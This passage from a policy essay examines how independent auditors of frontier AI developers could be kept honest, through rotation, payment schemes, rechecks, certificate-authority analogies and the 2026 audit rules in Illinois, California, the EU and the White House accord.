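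The main drawback is that each new assessor has to learn the developer's systems from scratch. If that takes two months, an assessor appointed for six months would spend a third of its time learning, while one appointed for two years would spend a twelfth. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial auditing, and auditing frontier AI is surely complex too. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of assessors. If only three can test models for dangerous knowledge of biology, a developer still has a one-in-three chance of getting its favourite.

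### Rotation and bans on consulting

Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to change clients after a set period, as auditors of listed British companies must. Rotation limits friendship and dependence between assessor and client, and an assessor who knows that a successor will soon read her files has a reason to be careful. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found signs of this among Chinese auditors, whose audits led to more corrections of companies' accounts in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year.

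But Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were inventing readings. Rotation does little good if the next auditor also depends on the client's goodwill. It is also expensive. In 2003 most large American accounting firms told Congress's Government Accountability Office that a first-year audit would cost over 20% more than later ones. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act did not require companies to rotate audit firms, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of it. With so few AI assessors, it may be better to rotate the person who signs the report than the whole organisation.

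A ban on consulting for audited clients removes another way to reward leniency, such as the other contracts Vale was giving its dam auditor at Brumadinho. Evidence from financial audits is mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs of managed profits at companies that bought more consulting from their auditors. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that consulting fees did not make auditors less likely to warn that a client might fail. A ban could still be worthwhile in AI if it covered only the developers an assessor audits. Goodfire, for example, could then help OpenAI's researchers study models and still assess a different developer. A ban on all consulting would deprive small assessors of income and make them more dependent on their remaining income.

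### Several assessors on one question

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking for standards for independent evaluators. They suggested that developers give several evaluation groups the same access their own safety staff have, Jefferson Public Radio reports. If each assessor independently finds 60% of breaches, three would together find about 94%. An assessor that deliberately leaves something out also risks another reporting it.

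In practice three AI assessors would find less than 94% of problems, because they use similar methods and will often miss the same things. They would also raise more false alarms than one would. If each wrongly reports a problem in 5% of sound systems, at least one of the three will do so in 14%. Every report must be published, or the developer will pick the most favorable one. Siegel-Singh would also have evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work.

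Three full assessments cost about three times as much as one, so this design is best kept for questions where a wrong answer could be disastrous. Back-checks on a sample are cheaper.

### How to pay a private regulator

Some researchers want governments to license private regulators of AI and require every developer to hire one. The government would set the targets, and the regulators would compete to find better ways of checking that developers meet them. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how the government should pay these regulators.

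In the model, a careful regulator spends one unit more than a careless one and catches 60% of unsafe developers. A careless regulator catches none. Developers can see whether their regulator is careful, and cutting corners on safety gets a product to market sooner. The interesting case is when developers are safe under a careful regulator and unsafe under a careless one. If the government pays 1.2 units, the regulators earn the following.

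| Payment scheme | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Flat: paid whatever happens | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty: paid for catching an unsafe developer | −1.0 | 0 |
| Vigilant: paid in advance, taken back if an unsafe developer gets through | 0.2 | 0 |

With flat payment, a careless regulator keeps the money that a careful one would spend on tests. With a bounty, the government pays a regulator only for catching unsafe developers. Developers behave safely when a careful regulator is watching, so that regulator catches nobody and loses its whole investment, however large the bounty. Vigilant payment rewards the careful regulator for the accidents and cheating it prevents, and it is the only one of these schemes that makes being careful more profitable than being careless.

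Bova and colleagues add that bounties tempt regulators to exaggerate. They warn that a reputation system can work like a bounty if it gives the most trust, and so the most work, to assessors who catch unsafe developers. Some AI assessors may already feel this pressure, because an alarming report attracts much more attention than a reassuring one.

Vigilant payment has a demanding requirement. The government has to discover what the regulator missed, and the model assumes that it always does. If it discovers only a fraction m of the misses, a careless regulator keeps its payment the rest of the time, and care pays only if

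payment × m > extra cost of careful work

If the government finds one miss in ten, the payment must be more than ten times the extra cost. Back-checks are one way to find a larger share of misses. Gujarat's bonus was a mild form of vigilant payment, because every auditor was paid, but those whose results differed most from the back-checks got less.

Complacency is also a problem in the model. If developers become safe out of habit, a careless regulator has no unsafe developers to miss and earns more than a careful one. Regulators then stop investing in careful oversight, and some developers start cutting corners again. The model's figures are assumptions, so it is better evidence about which schemes can fail than about how much to pay.

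### Whistleblowers, liability and insurance

An insider can reveal a false report that was never selected for a back-check. The leak of inspection lists to KPMG, for example, ended because a partner reported it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied large American corporate frauds and found that employees had exposed 17% of them and auditors 10%. In health care, where the law often gives whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41%.

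Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel for assessors to report attempts to interfere with their work, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. Developers' staff need such a channel at least as much, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had worked with outsiders. The channel costs little to run, though someone with security clearance has to sort serious reports from grudges and misunderstandings.

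Liability makes an assessor pay for harm that it negligently failed to prevent. It needs no inspectors, but it works slowly, as it did for the victims of PIP's breast implants. It also has little effect on small organisations. An assessor with $5 million cannot pay $500 million in damages, so a huge disaster would cost it no more than a moderate one. Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would want to know how the assessor works before covering it. Courts would also have to excuse honest mistakes, or assessors would refuse difficult work.

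Developers could also be insured against the harm they cause. An insurer that pays for accidents has good reason to choose a strict assessor. Germany's TÜV organisations began this way. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie would like insurers to offer lower premiums to developers that pass a credible assessment, but they admit that AI is harder to insure because one fault could harm many customers at once. An insurer with $10 billion also loses no more in a $200 billion disaster than in a $10 billion one. Insurance is therefore more promising for everyday harms than for the catastrophes that most worry frontier AI assessors.

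### When a public body should do the work

All the designs so far leave the assessment to private organisations. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine existing inspection systems, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the work themselves where failures could harm many outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, checking was difficult, and the information was sensitive. They did less where there were many companies to inspect, as with radio devices.

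The researchers use this to develop a procedure for choosing an auditor. They first ask whether the audit is critical to public safety, then who has the necessary staff, skills and access or could build them efficiently. They choose the auditor that best fits both answers. For AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests of severe risks when those tests require access to a model's internals or to secret information. Private auditors could check a developer's management, much of its security, and its results on standard tests, with a public body overseeing them.

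A government tester doesn't depend on the developer for future contracts, and its staff can hold security clearances. But Stein and colleagues estimate, in figures they call rough, that a public body in a large jurisdiction such as the United States would need hundreds of staff, and that a single threat might occupy up to a dozen auditors.

Their comparison describes who inspects what but doesn't measure whether the inspections work. Aviation is one of their examples of strong public involvement, yet the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees approve much of the 737 MAX. Bova and colleagues also give a reason for keeping private regulators. In their model, a government that inspects directly prevents more unsafe behaviour but holds back developers whose risks are worth taking. That result depends on assuming that the government always inspects at full strength, which few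 understaffed agencies do.

Public testing is probably most worthwhile where secrecy would otherwise keep out everyone except the developer's chosen partner.

### The warning from carbon offsets

Cary Coglianese, a law professor, and Cynthia Giles, who ran enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, are much more pessimistic about private auditors. In *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (*Science*, 2025), they point out that auditors had approved many of the offsets that later proved exaggerated. The sellers choose and pay those auditors, and research in many fields shows that this biases judgement even when auditors mean well. Giles does not oppose outside checks, however. While she was at the agency, it cited the Gujarat experiment as a guide to effective verification, as 3ie records.

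A company buys a carbon offset to pay for a cut in emissions elsewhere, such as the protection of a forest. The size of the cut is

emissions without the project − emissions with the project

An auditor of a forest carbon offset can count the trees but can't observe how many would have been felled without the project. If the owner never planned to fell them, the offset is worthless however accurate the count. Paying the auditor from a pool would make her less eager to please, and a back-check would count the same trees again, but neither would show what the owner would have done without the project.

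The objection to client payment applies fully to AI, but the measurement problem applies to only some AI claims. A second assessor can check whether a developer ran a test, switched on its monitoring or restricted access to a model, much as they can check pollution from a chimney. A claim that a model won't help anyone build a weapon over the next year is harder to check, like a claim about a carbon offset, because nobody can observe all the ways people might use the model. Rechecking can show that the evidence for such a claim is genuine, but two honest assessors may still disagree about what it implies.

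Offsets also differ from AI in that the buyer and the seller both usually gain from a generous count, so neither complains. Companies that build on an AI model have some reason to want a strict assessor, at least for faults that would hurt their own business.

### Removing one certifier from the web

Even a well-designed system will have some bad assessors, and it has to be able to drop them without discrediting the others. Browser makers do this regularly. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser looks for a digital certificate showing that the site controls its web address. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and the website owners usually pay them. Browser makers keep lists of the authorities they trust.

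In July 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. DigiNotar noticed the break-in that month but did not warn browser makers. Someone used the Google certificate to spy on people's e-mail, mostly in Iran, until a user there reported a browser warning in late August. Within days the main browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and in September it went bankrupt. The Dutch government had to quickly replace certificates on many of its websites, but certificates from other authorities kept working.

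Browser makers have since made false certificates easier to find. Since 2018 Google's Chrome has accepted new certificates only if they appear in public logs. Each log publishes a fingerprint calculated from all its entries, so nobody can delete or alter an entry without being detected. Google can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested.

In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large and long-established authority, because the company had broken the industry's rules for years and had not kept its promises to improve. Certificates logged before a date that November stayed valid until they expired, so customers had time to switch. Entrust could not get around the deadline by backdating certificates, because the logs recorded when each one appeared. Mozilla and Apple also withdrew their trust, and in 2025 Entrust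 sold its certificate business to a competitor.

An AI equivalent would need a public register of assessments. The assessor would enter the model version, the question, the method and the date before starting work, and the result afterwards. A developer that hired three assessors and published one report would have to explain the other two. If an assessor failed, readers could find every result that depended on it and treat its older work differently from its newer work, as Chrome did with Entrust's certificates.

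Somebody would also have to take the role that browser makers have with certificate authorities. Large customers, insurers, cloud companies or a regulator could refuse to accept assessments from an organisation they no longer trusted. Cloud companies have the most direct control over which models businesses can use, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in frontier developers. Browser makers have conflicts of interest too, since Google runs its own certificate authority. But they publish the reasons for their decisions and discuss many failures in public, and whoever takes the role for AI should at least do the same.

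Replacing an assessor would be much harder than replacing a certificate authority. A website can get a new certificate in minutes, often for free, because a computer can check who controls a web address. A new AI assessment may take months, so someone would have to keep spare assessors trained and cleared for access in case one failed.

### What a recheck costs

A Gujarat back-check required technicians, standard instruments and a factory visit. Fully repeating an AI assessment may require people whom every developer and assessor is trying to hire. Apollo's work at OpenAI took six people four months. Rechecks that take less work are possible, but they reveal less.

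| Recheck | What it can expose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read a sample of the original logs | Invented runs and wrong scores | Days of expert time |
| Rerun some tests on the same model version | Unrepeatable results or a substituted model | Computing power, and a stored copy of the model |
| Have a new team test the same ability by its own methods | Weak elicitation or too narrow a test | Weeks of specialist time |
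| Repeat the investigation inside the developer | Evidence that the assessor overlooked or left out | Nearly the full cost of the original |

A checker can detect invented test runs by reading a small random sample of an assessor's logs. If the assessor invented 5% of its runs, a checker who could recognise an invented one would need to read the logs of only 60 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the checker could not tell from the logs whether a more skilful tester could have got the model to do something dangerous.

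Full repeats take up teams that could be assessing something new. If ten teams can each do one assessment a year, and every fifth assessment gets a full repeat, the teams can complete only about eight new ones. The repeats are worthwhile if they make assessors much more honest. Suppose each assessment finds eight breaches and assessors report half of them. Without repeats, the public learns of 40 breaches a year. If the threat of a repeat raises the share reported to 80%, the public learns of about 53. But if assessors already report more than five-sixths of what they find, full repeats at this rate would reduce the number of breaches the public learns of, not counting any that the repeats themselves uncover.

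Some rechecks are impossible because they would need too much computing power. No outside assessor can afford to repeat a developer's largest training run, so assessors have to rely on saved copies of the model and records made during the run. The developer must keep both, preferably under a rule against deleting them until the period for rechecks has passed.

Every recheck also gives more people access to secrets. A checker could use the same supervised room and computers as the original assessor, which limits leaks but lets the developer know who is checking what. Government testers with security clearances could do the most sensitive rechecks. Whoever does a recheck should choose the sample only after the assessor has filed its report, so that neither the assessor nor the developer can prepare the sampled files in advance.

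Gujarat's regulator postponed rechecks, which is easy to do because the original report already looks finished. Funders of AI assessments would do well to set aside money, staff and access rights for rechecks before the first assessment starts.

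## Laws and standards for AI assessors

Illinois, California and the European Union have adopted rules for AI assessors, but none requires anyone to recheck an assessor's work. Illinois will make large developers hire an auditor every year, but it does not license auditors. California will register auditors and can remove bad ones, but it does not make frontier developers hire any.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

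The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It applies mainly to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue over $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, each of them must hire a third party every year to check whether it complies with the law's main safety section. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

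That section requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The auditor therefore has to determine whether the developer has followed its own framework, which OpenAI's four embedded assessments do not check. But the developer writes the framework, including the threshold at which it considers a model dangerous. If the developer sets that threshold too high, an honest auditor will still report that it complied.

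The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The developer must not tie the fee to the result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consulting contract would count. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, but no official checks this before the audit begins.

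Auditors will have a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. Outside auditors have haggled over access at OpenAI, and this right should reduce the need for that. The developer can still require auditors to read documents only on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. These are reasonable precautions against leaks, but an auditor without records has little to show anyone who later wants to check her work.

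The law doesn't mention interviews with staff. It protects employees who report serious dangers to officials or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report them to the auditor. An engineer who told the auditor that a monitoring system had been switched off would be protected only if another law applied.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must describe the auditor's methods, the information she reviewed and any conflicts of interest on her team. Outsiders will learn much more than they did from the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring by METR and Redwood Research. But the developer makes the redactions, and state officials are entitled only to the redacted report, although another clause allows for the possibility that they may sometimes hold a full copy. A developer could use the redactions to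 withhold an awkward passage from the people who enforce the law.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. For the smallest companies covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of yearly revenue. The law has no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, and gives the state no power to bar her from future audits. Prosecutors could still use general fraud laws, but they would usually have to prove that she knew the report was false.

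### California's register of auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI assessors in September 2026. One of them, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A team that tests how well a model can hack would probably not have to register. California also does not yet require audits of frontier developers, so the register may have little relevance to them at first.

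To register, an auditor pays a fee and describes its services, procedures and certifications. The law doesn't require the state to examine the auditor's competence first, so registration is much weaker evidence of competence than accreditation. Auditors must display their registration number in all advertising, where it may look like a mark of approval. The state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement, but many people who see the advertisements will never read it.

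The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter than those in Illinois. Nobody may discuss a job with the audited company while working on its audit. This rule would have kept METR's evaluator off the Anthropic assessment if that assessment had been a covered audit. Auditors may not judge their own past work or assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped this provision. An auditor can therefore start job talks the day after she finishes, so she still has a reason to please the company during the audit.

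Licensed accountants are exempt from many of these rules if they follow their own profession's standards. The state's accountancy board, rather than the agency that runs the register, investigates complaints about them.

An auditor's report must describe gaps in the evidence and in her access. Apollo had to negotiate with OpenAI for the right to disclose such limits. But California law does not require anyone to publish the report, so an auditor there has to disclose these limits only to her client.

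Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and auditors may not stop their own employees from doing so. The agency may then investigate, and a violation is grounds for removing the auditor from the register and referring the case to the state's attorney general. Auditors must keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years, so an investigator could reopen an old audit after an accident. But the agency has no duty to look at an audit that nobody has complained about, and a client that has bought a lenient audit is unlikely to complain.

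### California's verification organisations

The second law, SB 813, requires closer scrutiny of assessors (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The state will designate some auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). Applicants must show that they are qualified and describe the tests and methods they plan to use. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to work out the rules, but in September Governor Newsom ordered it to publish the criteria by 1 May 2027 (Asianet Newsable, *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*).

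The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing IVOs that cover false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO will report annually on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. But an IVO may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, and has no right of access to that company's models or records. The groups that advise on the rules must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know a lot about testing models, but their employers would benefit from lenient rules.

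No developer has to use an IVO. An early version of the bill gave developers a strong reason to volunteer, because they could use a model's certificate as a defence if someone sued over an injury. Legislators first weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove, and then removed it. Under the final law, an audit that follows an approved standard is relevant to a lawsuit but does not decide it.

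The change protects victims when an IVO certifies a developer too leniently. If the certificate had been a complete defence, a developer might have saved hundreds of millions of dollars by finding an IVO willing to issue one. But without the defence, developers may see little reason to pay for an IVO.

### Markets for private regulators

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, Andrew Freedman's non-profit, as the source of the bill. Fathom's proposal resembles the "regulatory markets" that the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described in 2023. In such a market, as in the model by Bova and colleagues, every developer must hire one of several competing private regulators. The government sets a target, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a serious accident, and can revoke the licence of any regulator that misses it.

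The scheme is meant to combine public goals with private expertise. A private regulator can pay its staff more than a government can, change its tests every month and sell a good method to many clients. Fathom's version is voluntary, and developers that join get some protection from lawsuits. Freedman argues that separating the technical work from political choices would "insulate the facts".

The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, calls the idea "catastrophically flawed". He expects verifiers to do the minimum that the government requires and to compete on speed and cost, as rating agencies, which also had government approval, did before the 2008 crash. Penalties came too late and were too small to threaten the agencies, while an agency that refused to join in would have lost business immediately. Some customers of AI companies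 might prefer a lightly checked model, because they would suffer only a small part of the harm from a disaster.

A verifier's speed may matter much more to a developer than its fee. Suppose a new model will earn $50 million a week, a strict verifier takes six weeks and a lenient one takes two. The developer loses $200 million by choosing the strict verifier, so it would hardly affect the choice if the lenient one charged a few million dollars more.

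Defenders of the scheme reply that a lenient verifier would lose its licence, but that threat can deter leniency only if somebody looks for bad certificates. In the same example, suppose the licence is worth $20 million in future profits. If the government discovers one bad certificate in ten and revokes the licence each time, issuing one costs the verifier $2 million on average, so a contract that brings in $3 million of profit would still be worth it. If the government caught half, the expected cost would be $10 million, and the contract would no longer be worth it.

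The government would have trouble identifying lax verifiers from results alone, because disasters are rare. A verifier whose clients together run a 1% risk of a catastrophe each year has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, compared with 99% for a verifier whose clients run a tenth of that risk. Officials would have to inspect the verifiers' work instead, which requires the same scarce experts as verification itself.

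Experience elsewhere mostly supports Scholl. New York's state-licensed garages still passed more cars when they had more competitors. Governments also hesitate to close a large firm when few others could replace it. Scholl mentions that an accounting firm for FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of only $745,000.

He is less convincing when he says that assigning verifiers at random would destroy the competition meant to improve their methods. A government could keep verifiers competing on accuracy by giving more assignments to those whose work held up best when rechecked, much as accurate auditors earned more in the Gujarat experiment.

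### The Californian experts' report

Hadfield was one of four experts who advised on a report that Newsom released on 18 November 2026. Its main proposals are that the state set basic safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These measures would give California most of what its two laws lack.

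CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California would also license IVOs and could revoke the licences of those without enough independence or technical skill. The report recommends that the state consider assigning assessors itself, instead of letting AI companies hire them. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers.

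The proposal to fund a public computing service with a surcharge on auditors' fees is more doubtful. A 10% surcharge would add $1 million to a $10 million audit but only $100,000 to a superficial $1 million one, so developers would have another reason to pick the cheaper audit if they can choose their auditor. A charge based on each developer's computing or revenue would raise money without discouraging thorough audits.

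None of this is law. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to act quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### The European Union

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must test them and reduce any "systemic risks", meaning risks large enough to affect much of society. But the Act itself doesn't require these developers to hire an outside assessor.

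The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but following it is a convenient way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In that chapter, developers promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with two main exceptions. They can skip the outside test if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator.

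The shortage of assessors makes the second exception important. A developer chooses its own evaluators, so one that doesn't want an outside test could offer a short deadline and poor terms, then report that nobody suitable had applied. The Commission could challenge that claim, but it would have to find out which evaluators were available and why they declined.

The code provides for evaluators to have enough access, information and time to do their work, but how much is enough is open to dispute. Developers send the Commission's AI Office the evaluators' reports, or an explanation of why there are none. They publish only a summary of their own safety report, and only where this is necessary to deal with systemic risks, so the public may never read what the evaluators found.

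The Commission's powers are much stronger. It can evaluate a model itself if a developer's documents do not settle whether the developer complies, or if it suspects a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is up to €300 million, many times the largest fine in Illinois. The Act leaves the procedure for these evaluations, including how the Commission selects experts, to more detailed rules.

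This is the closest any of these regimes comes to an assessor that the developer neither chooses nor pays. However, the Commission does not have to use these powers on any particular model, and it does not license the evaluators whom developers hire under the code. The EU has stricter rules for notified bodies, but those bodies do not certify general-purpose models.

### The accord and the FRONTIER Act

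On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the National Law Review, the accord has four layers. Each company monitors its models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent directors then reads both sets of findings and makes sure the company deals with any problems.

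The last layer could help an assessor, because managers would find it harder to suppress a finding that goes directly to directors. It would help more if those directors also hired the assessor and decided whether to rehire it, but the accord doesn't provide for that. It also doesn't specify who counts as independent, what the assessor may see, or whether anyone must publish the results.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. The White House's 31 December deadline may still lead some companies to sign contracts with outside auditors.

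The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Republican Representative Jay Obernolte supports the bill and that Democrat Ted Lieu called for a committee vote on it in September.

A federal law could also replace much of the Illinois law. Developers may comply with the Illinois law by following federal rules that the state has designated, but the state can designate only rules that are substantially equivalent to its own and require independent audits. The accord would not qualify because it has no binding audit requirements.

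### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report that a developer complies with the law even if one has read a few documents and the other has spent a year examining the company's systems. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 would let readers tell these reports apart. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring covers every copy of a model running inside the company. The right-hand column below gives invented examples of what an auditor might conclude at each level.

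| Level | What the auditor sees, roughly | What she could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents, staff and model access that the company arranges for a limited time | The claim fits the evidence the company supplied |
| 2 | More internal records over a longer period, from across the organisation | The claim also fits records she chose and checked, but a determined deception could have escaped her |
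| 3 | Extensive access, with little taken on the company's word | Significant deception about the monitoring is unlikely |
| 4 | Continuous access, with technical checks that the company cannot easily fake | She can rule out significant deception |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, but they might eventually be useful for agreements between rival countries that would not trust each other's companies.

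None of the laws adopts these levels. An auditor in Illinois would have enough access for level 1 and perhaps level 2, but she could do much less and still sign a report. If the law required her to state her level, readers would at least know how much she had taken on trust. But auditors might exaggerate their level, so somebody would have to check it.

The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could read the files of finished audits, as the PCAOB does. California's agency will have some of the same powers, because it can investigate and remove auditors, but no law requires it to read a regular sample of their files. In Illinois, there may be few files to read if developers do not let auditors keep notes. Developers could store the notes on their own premises for a future inspector, if the auditor first seals them so that nobody can alter them.

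### What evaluators and critics want

More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for evaluators to have full editorial control over their findings and to reduce, as well as disclose, their conflicts of interest. The signatories include a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. AEF-1 already covers disclosure. Editorial control would be a larger change, since even in Illinois the developer can redact the auditor's report before publishing it.

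The letter is addressed to companies, and some people doubt that the law can do better. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned in Jefferson Public Radio's article that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. Assessors may then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, replied that strong legal requirements can prevent tests that are only for show.

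Both could be right, depending on what the law requires. A company that only has to obtain a signature has an incentive to buy the cheapest one. It has less room for a token effort if it must admit an assessor chosen by someone else and publish her findings. The laws of 2026 mostly require less than that, as the table below shows. The table omits the FRONTIER Act and the Californian experts' proposals, which are not in force. "Penalties" means penalties for an assessor that makes a false report, excluding those under general fraud laws.

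| Safeguard | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | EU Act and code | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by someone other than the developer | Absent | Absent | Absent | Optional: experts appointed by the Commission | Absent |
| Outside assignment | Absent | Absent | Absent | Optional: the Commission may appoint experts | Absent |
| Guaranteed access | Required: all necessary materials | Absent, but the auditor must report gaps | Absent | Required if the Commission demands it; otherwise promised in the code | Absent |
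| Back-checks | Absent | Optional: the agency may investigate complaints | Absent | Optional: the Commission may test the model itself | Absent |
| Penalties | Absent: fines fall on the developer | Optional: removal and referral to the attorney general | Optional: suspension or loss of designation | Absent: fines fall on the developer | Absent |
| Public reports | Required, with redactions by the developer | Absent: the report goes to the client | Absent: yearly reports cover methods, not findings | Optional: summaries in some cases | Absent |
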